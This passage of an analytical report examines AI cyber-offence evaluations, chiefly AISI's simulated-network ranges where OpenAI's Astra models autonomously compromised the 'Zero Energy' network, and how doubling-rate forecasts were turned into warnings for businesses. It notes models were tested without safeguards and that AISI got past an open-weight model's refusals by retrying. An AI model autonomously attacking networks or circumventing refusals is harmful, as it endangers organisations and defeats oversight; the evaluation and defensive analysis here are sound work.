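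By May, AISI had also tested the stronger version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their scores over ten attempts would still differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the Cooling Tower result, because no earlier model had completed that range.

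Testers outside AISI also found models capable but inconsistent. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes defences on some of its machines. Models tested on it by June could exploit real weaknesses in websites and move through networks like a company's. But their results varied widely between attempts, they struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and they left warning signs for defenders.

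At first, only one or two companies' models could attack weakly defended networks, but others soon could too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, concluded in August that autonomous attacks of this kind were "no longer confined to a small set of closed models".

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used the range, and AISI published the results on 1 December.

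The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on cyber security, helped review its design. The network keeps the company's corporate, management and research systems separate. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and security software looks for signs of attack.

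Zero Energy differs from the earlier ranges mainly in that the AI Security Institute (AISI) planted no route through the network. On The Last Ones, AISI had planted weaknesses that it knew led to the goal. On Zero Energy, the agent had to discover whether a route existed. This makes a success more impressive, but a string of failures would have been hard to interpret, because AISI had no planted solution to show that the range was solvable. There was also no ready-made list of steps for awarding partial credit.

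AISI gave the agents a goal and no hints. To pass, an agent had to obtain and submit a scrambled copy of the password that controls the research systems, so the result is as easy to check as a flag.

| Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

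GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault in the test infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra might not always succeed, even though it did so twelve times in a row. A model that solved the range 78% of the time would have about one chance in 20 of solving it in all twelve attempts. Even a 78% success rate would be well above the three or six successes in ten that models had managed on The Last Ones, and close to the 80% standard AISI uses for its time horizons. All twelve attempts were on the same network, so they give little idea of how often the model would succeed on a different one.

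Pass rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed little more than a third of the other model's time and about two-fifths of the money. Its consistency also lowers the cost of each successful attack. At $168 an attempt, a model that succeeded 30% of the time would cost $560 per success.

Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines cited the five hours, although a typical run took about three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this doesn't compare AI attackers with human ones.

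The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range and takes it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. The ranges themselves may explain part of the difference, though, since a model has less need for original research when the tester has planted a weakness for it to find.

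OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level on its risk scale. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating.

### What was missing from the simulated company

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, which normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore do not show what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. They are a better guide to what could happen if someone got round the safeguards, or if a model of similar ability had none. OpenAI says it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than before and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

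The agents also had a head start. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the network's set-up let them reach protected internal systems from the beginning, although they still had no login. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models had unintentionally started "from a position of assumed compromise".

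Security testers often start inside a network on purpose, because attackers do get in, for example with a stolen password. Despite the mistake, the result is still a useful test of what a model can do from inside the network, but it isn't evidence that a model can break in from outside. AISI plans to include separate tests starting outside and inside the network in the next version of the range.

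Zero Energy's defences were automatic, and no person or other AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted over 15 hours, and one by GPT-6 Astra over 42, which would give a real security team time to notice something. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the NCSC observed in March that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The Zero Energy test cannot show whether that is also true of the Astra models, because they had no reason to avoid detection.

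In April, AISI said its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy includes security software but no real-time incident response. Until AISI adds that, the ranges will measure whether a model can find a way through a network, but not if it can do so before somebody stops it.

The simulated company was also unusual in that it was small and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that isolates passwords and other credentials from the rest of the machine, because it worked badly inside the simulation. This may have made the range easier, since the attack ended with the theft of a credential. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

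Other differences probably made the range harder to attack than a real network. It had no employees to deceive and none of the neglected old systems that accumulate in a large company. AISI also gave the agents no internet access, so they could not look anything up. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Haigh also warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team.

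The Jakarta Post reports that AISI calls its findings conservative and says readers should treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' general ability, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their results. It is less convincing for performance on the range itself, because the agents began with more access than AISI had intended and might have done worse without it. A perfect score on Zero Energy also does not establish a minimum success rate against real companies, which may have defenders.

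### Comparing the ranges with the spring trend

The range results suggest that progress since April has been faster than a doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview, so at that rate the time horizon would have slightly more than doubled. On the same invented curve as before, that growth would raise the success rate on The Last Ones from the stronger Mythos Preview's 60% to about 76%. But in every run it finished, GPT-6 Astra solved a network that AISI considers significantly harder.

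The results are closer to the steeper trend that AISI found when it allowed 50 million tokens. That trend suits this comparison better because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If the horizon doubled every 2.9 months, as calculated earlier for the higher limit, the expected success rate on The Last Ones would be about 83%. A model with that success rate would have about a one in eight chance of succeeding in all 11 attempts. GPT-6 Astra's record would therefore not be very surprising on a range no harder than The Last Ones.

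Whether GPT-6 Astra also beat the steeper trend depends on how much harder Zero Energy is, which AISI says it cannot quantify precisely. The set-up mistake makes the question more difficult to answer, because the agents faced an easier version of the range than AISI had designed.

AISI's staff knew the spring trend and had seen Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceed it, but they still expected Zero Energy to last beyond 2026. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", according to Engadget. The failed forecast shows that either progress was faster or the range was easier than AISI expected, but it doesn't measure how fast capabilities are improving.

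To calculate a doubling time from the ranges, AISI would need to know how long Zero Energy takes a human expert. If it took 40 hours, twice as long as The Last Ones, the length of attack that the best models can complete would have doubled in five months, which is close to the spring trend. If it took 80 hours, the doubling time would be two and a half months, and if it took 320 hours, a little over five weeks. The higher success rate on Zero Energy would shorten all three figures, but two ranges are too few to calculate by how much.

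A single range can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If one obstacle blocks the only way through, a model that cannot get past it scores zero, and a slightly better model may succeed every time. Results on a broader set of tests suggest that something like this happened on Zero Energy. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on several multi-step attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement for models released a few months apart, but much smaller than the change on Zero Energy from no successes to 11 out of 11.

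Irregular, which has also built tasks for AISI, found a similar pattern when it asked the two models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy therefore does not mean it had reached the limit of what such tests can measure.

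It is also uncertain when AI could first solve Zero Energy. AISI has published results on the range only for OpenAI's models, so another company's model may have been able to solve it earlier. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the tests showed the Astra models were far better than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but AISI has published no result for Mythos Preview on Zero Energy. AISI plans to test other companies' models on the range, which would at least allow a comparison under the same conditions.

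## From a doubling rate to a warning to prepare

The doubling rate was one premise in an argument about what every British business should do. Kendall and Jarvis began with Mythos Preview, which AISI had found substantially more capable at cyber offence than any earlier model. They added that capabilities were now doubling twice as fast as before. They cited OpenAI's expansion of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme the previous evening as a sign that the advance was not confined to one company. They concluded that businesses should prepare for capabilities to increase rapidly "over the next year".

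The ministers' point about OpenAI had the least evidence at the time. The programme gives approved security professionals access to OpenAI's cyber models, and a company can expand such a programme without having made a better model. But two weeks later, AISI supported the ministers' point when it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks.

The ministers' advice to businesses also depends on unstated assumptions that attackers will get hold of such models, that success in tests will carry over to real companies, and that defenders will gain less from AI than attackers. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that criminals would target ordinary companies of every size and go where defences were weakest. They did not say when criminals would have a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations.

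They also did not say that businesses had only months to prepare. The only period they gave was a year, and it referred to the growth of AI capabilities, not to a deadline for businesses.

### How others repeated the claim

Security companies quickly made the claim more urgent. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at Huntress, a company that sells cyber defences. Patel said that AI capabilities "in cyber offence" were doubling every four months, restoring a qualifier the ministers had left out. He also said that the window for businesses to get their defences in order was closing faster than anyone had anticipated. The ministers had not mentioned such a window.

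The communications regulator, Ofcom, was more cautious about the rate. Natalie Black, a director there, wrote to operators of essential services six days after the ministers' letter. Her letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), kept the warning about the next year but left out the doubling rate. She also called Mythos Preview "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities, where the ministers had written "substantially". A board could easily draw different conclusions from those two words. Both have some basis in the AI Security Institute's evaluation, which found continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

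In May the FCA, which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. It gives no growth rate, but it says the cyber capabilities of current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve. This is a stronger claim about current models than the ministers had made, and the statement doesn't specify which tasks it covers. The tasks matter because a model can find flaws in code faster than any person and still fail to complete an attack on a network, as the early version of Mythos Preview did in seven of ten attempts.

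Some later versions of the claim misstate what AISI measured. Kiteworks' *AI Attack Autonomy Doubles Every 4.7 Months* gives the right number but attributes it to end-to-end penetration tests, in which testers attack a whole corporate network. AISI calculated the rate only from self-contained tasks. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* correctly rounds the doubling time to about five months but applies it to "reliable autonomous cyber operations", which also sounds like whole attacks.

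### Where "only months" came from

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in May that organisations would have to deal with growing risks "in the coming months" and that there was "a critical window to build resilience". It did not say how long the window would last. AISI's evidence does not show when AI will reach a given level of capability, so no one could use it to calculate an end date.

On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a similar warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and adds: "The timeline is not years, it is months." It also warns that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months.

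News outlets interpreted this timeline in at least three ways. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) applied it to the attacks, although the agencies had written that adversaries were already using AI. CyberScoop reported that advanced hacking models were months away from public availability, a prediction that does not appear in the agencies' statement. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) stayed closer to the statement, reporting that AI would outpace existing security knowledge within months.

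The wording about preparation appeared in August, after more than 100 companies signed an open letter on cyber defence. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* opens by referring to a "limited window" and predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised this as a warning that organisations "only have months to prepare". Several signatories sell AI models or security products, so they have both relevant knowledge and a commercial interest in the warning.

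Official forecasts from later in the year give different periods for different events. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the UK faced a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents "in the coming months". ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the agency expected repeated AI-powered attacks on national infrastructure over the next two years, so a water company and a small retailer could take different deadlines from the same NCSC report.

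### From a doubling time to a date

A doubling time of four months does not mean that anyone has four months. It gives a date only in combination with a starting point and a target. If the horizon keeps doubling every T months, the time it takes to reach a target is

t = T × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Eight hours, a full working day for a human expert, is 30 times the 16-minute horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To reach it, the horizon has to double almost five times, since log₂ 30 is about 4.9. The table also includes targets of one hour and 20 hours. The 20-hour target is AISI's estimate of how long The Last Ones takes an expert.

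| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 minutes | Months if T = 8 | Months if T = 4.7 | Months if T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.9 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 8 hours | 4.9 | 39 | 23 | 20 |
| 20 hours | 6.2 | 50 | 29 | 25 |

Shortening the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 brings the eight-hour target forward by 16 months, so the forecast date depends heavily on whether growth really sped up. Using the ministers' four months instead of AISI's 4.7 brings the target forward by only about three more months.

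Other choices matter more than those three months. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon about sevenfold, as much as they would gain in 13 months at AISI's rate. An attacker who accepts a 50% chance of success instead of 80% could also attempt longer tasks. If the 50% horizon for hacking is four to six times the 80% horizon, as METR found for its own tasks, the difference equals another nine to 12 months of progress.

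The starting point has also moved. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, a doubling every 4.7 months would bring the best models to eight hours in August 2027. But by July 2026, AISI estimated that the best models were already at about two hours. At the same rate, the two remaining doublings would take about nine months, which moves the date up to spring 2027. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the models' estimated horizon was 14 hours, already past the target.

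Nobody has shown that eight hours is the point at which models become dangerous to companies. There may be no such point, since a model that can exploit an unpatched website in ten minutes can harm a company that has one. If the eight-hour target is ten times too high or too low, the predicted date is off by nearly 16 months at AISI's doubling rate.

### When attackers get the models

Criminals do not immediately benefit from a dangerous capability in a model that only its developer and a few partners can use. They can try to get around the safeguards on a closed model, but an open-weight model is easier to misuse because its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. Measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is therefore one way to estimate when attackers will have a capability.

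AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The strongest open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On the narrow tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 but then stalled, and its final result was level with that of Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

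The results for a second open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, show how much the lag depends on the test. It matched the five-month-old Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but did worse on the range The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best closed model for cyber tasks even when new. AISI has few ranges and considers them weaker evidence about the lag. The narrow comparison is also limited, because only eight of its 70 tasks were at expert level.

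Neither safeguards nor price would have held attackers back. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. At list prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. The lag is a better basis for a deadline than the doubling time because it measures how long defenders have between a capability's first appearance and its release without controls. If the lag is five months, defenders have five months to prepare for what today's best closed model can do, whether the horizon doubles every four months or every eight.

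The NCSC used the lag to make a forecast in December, after two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh put the lag at four to six months. Help Net Security quotes his conclusion that open models will likely have comparable cyber capabilities during 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in about September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a lag of four to six months would give dates between January and May 2027, though Haigh's forecast also allows for later in the year.

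That caution is sensible. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The Astra models are a further jump. Developers of open-weight models might need longer to catch up, or might decide not to release the weights of a model that can break into hardened networks.

### How long defenders need

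A deadline also depends on how long a company needs to prepare. Joining a warning service may take an afternoon, while replacing an old control system in a factory can take years. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* cites an estimate that organisations can fix only about one in ten of their open vulnerabilities a month. At that pace, even if no new ones appeared, a company would need almost seven months to halve its backlog and 22 months to clear nine-tenths of it. A company can reduce its risk sooner by fixing the most exposed systems first, and the NCSC now wants fixes for internet-connected systems within hours.

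For example, a hypothetical company might need a year to replace its oldest systems and believe that serious harm will begin once attackers have a model with an eight-hour horizon under AISI's usual token limit. If horizons double every 4.7 months from July 2026, the best closed models would reach that level in about nine months. Open-weight models would follow four to seven months later, between August and November 2027, so the company would have to start work within one to four months of July 2026. With a doubling time of four months, it would have about six weeks less.

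The answer changes if the company instead believes that a model like Mythos Preview is already dangerous enough. Closed models reached that level in April 2026, so with the same lag, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026. AISI's July tests were too early to check this. Even if the company had started on the day the ministers sent their letter, it would have finished months too late. This second calculation doesn't use the doubling time, because the best models had already reached the threshold.

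Some companies may therefore have "only months" to prepare, and others even less. But that estimate depends on assumptions about what is dangerous, who has access and how slowly the company works, none of which are part of the ministers' figure.

### From test networks to real companies

When the ministers wrote, the evidence about whole attacks came from small simulated networks without defenders. Quinn stressed in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. AISI repeated in May that it could not determine this from its results.

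This is a good objection to applying the results to a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but a much weaker one for a small business with outdated software and nobody watching the network. Kendall and Jarvis addressed companies of every size, and those with the worst defences most resemble AISI's early ranges.

Haigh drew a similar distinction in December. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could by themselves compromise a proportion of British company networks, but he did not estimate that proportion. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, he singled out networks that fall short of the government's security standards and expected such attacks to be detectable.

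An attacker also has to get in first, which AISI's early ranges did not test. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report began with a flaw in an internet-facing application, a deceptive message, a misused account or a remote-access service. AISI's narrow tasks include attacks on websites, but not deception. The doubling rate is therefore little evidence of how well AI can exploit some of the most common ways into a company.

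### From capability to attacks

If attacks simply followed capability, the NCSC should have seen a sharp rise. Its figures for the 12 months to August 2026 are mixed.

| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The earlier figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents*. Reports rose by 6% in the following year, but nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. AISI's trend implies that the time horizon grew almost sixfold over the same 12 months.

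These counts do not refute the warning. Mythos Preview appeared only in the eighth month of the later year, and few attackers could have used it. The NCSC also sees only the attacks that victims report or its own staff discover, and a handful of large campaigns can change the yearly total. But the counts show that the growth rate of attacks cannot be inferred from that of capability.

One reason is that many serious attackers were already skilled. Horne said in a lecture that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that about three-quarters of them had suspected links to states. AI lets a state with its own hackers attack faster and more often, but the state could already carry out such attacks. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber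 threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from AISI's April results that a human expert would do the same job as Mythos Preview more cheaply, quickly and reliably. If so, a criminal group that already had an expert had little reason to switch to the model. The comparison matters less for groups that could not find an expert at any price, which were the ones the ministers were worried about.

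Later results have also made Bowley's calculation out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy on every attempt, at a median cost of $168. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would pay for less than two hours of an expert's work. Even the easier range, The Last Ones, takes an expert an estimated 20 hours.

Attackers have begun to use AI, though the public evidence mostly concerns familiar kinds of attack. The NCSC has observed Russian groups adapting and retraining open models, according to ITPro. Google has disrupted a campaign in which attackers used AI to help exploit a previously unknown flaw. In December Engadget reported that an AI-powered hack had taken down some Department for Work and Pensions online services for days, although "AI-powered" can cover anything from an AI-written email to an autonomous attack. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports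 that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack.

### Whether defenders gain as much

A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on defensive uses of AI, including hardening systems and detecting threats. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that Project DROMOS, a pilot in which the government tried AI on its own code, uncovered hundreds of potential vulnerabilities.

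Lawyers Weekly compares the alarm over Mythos Preview with the reaction to SATAN, a 1990s program that searched networks for weaknesses. Attackers used it, but defenders also used it to get better at finding and fixing flaws, and neither side gained a lasting advantage. A better tool for finding weaknesses therefore need not favour attackers for long. But SATAN only found weaknesses, and a person still had to use them to break in, while AISI's tests measure whether a model can do both.

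Defenders also have more to do than attackers after finding a flaw. They must write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine, whereas an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Some old systems cannot take updates. The financial authorities asked firms to fix vulnerabilities faster but warned that doing so carries operational risks.

Futurescot reports the NCSC's warning that frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* quotes Horne's view that the longer-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use frontier AI themselves. Both could be true, because suppliers can remove a flaw from future products long before every customer has replaced the old ones.

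The balance will also differ between companies. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, and those with old technology and little money to become more attractive targets. A single doubling time for offence cannot show that a large bank could become safer while its smaller suppliers become less safe.

### The case for acting early

The best argument for the ministers' advice hardly depends on the rate. Kendall and Jarvis asked for measures the government already recommended against ordinary attacks, and wrote that certification under the Cyber Essentials scheme was neither expensive nor difficult for most businesses. A company that followed the advice would be better protected against existing attacks even if AI progress stalled. If progress continued, a company that had waited might have to do the same work during an attack.

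Suppose basic protection costs a company £3,000 a year and a serious attack would cost it £200,000. The protection pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by 1.5 percentage points. A company with poor defences may well get that reduction even if AI doesn't change, and a rise in attacks would make the protection more worthwhile.

Some well-known sceptics give much the same advice. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted the WannaCry attack in 2017, argues that established defences such as dividing up a network and changing passwords automatically still work, and that none of them requires an AI model. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with these conclusions but criticises how Hutchins reaches them. Hutchins accepts the security company CrowdStrike's finding that intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread from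 the first machine, but rejects its figure for AI-enabled attacks, which comes from the same data. They disagree about how much AI has changed, but a company can adopt the defences either way.

Haigh accepted that the NCSC's advice was not new but said it had become more urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Sceptics can reasonably ask how much urgency the evidence supports, because some of what officials now want is expensive. Horne has complained that the country got away for decades with "doing tech on the cheap", and replacing neglected systems costs far more than a certificate.

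If the invented company had to spend £30,000 a year on new systems, the work would pay for itself only if it lowered the yearly chance of the £200,000 attack by at least 15 percentage points. That spending is hard to justify unless the company is already in serious danger or expects attacks to become much more common. If it spends too early, it may also buy equipment that it would not have chosen two years later. Because timing matters here, the NCSC's forecast for open-weight models in 2027 is more useful to the company than the doubling rate, since it at least estimates when attackers will have a particular capability.
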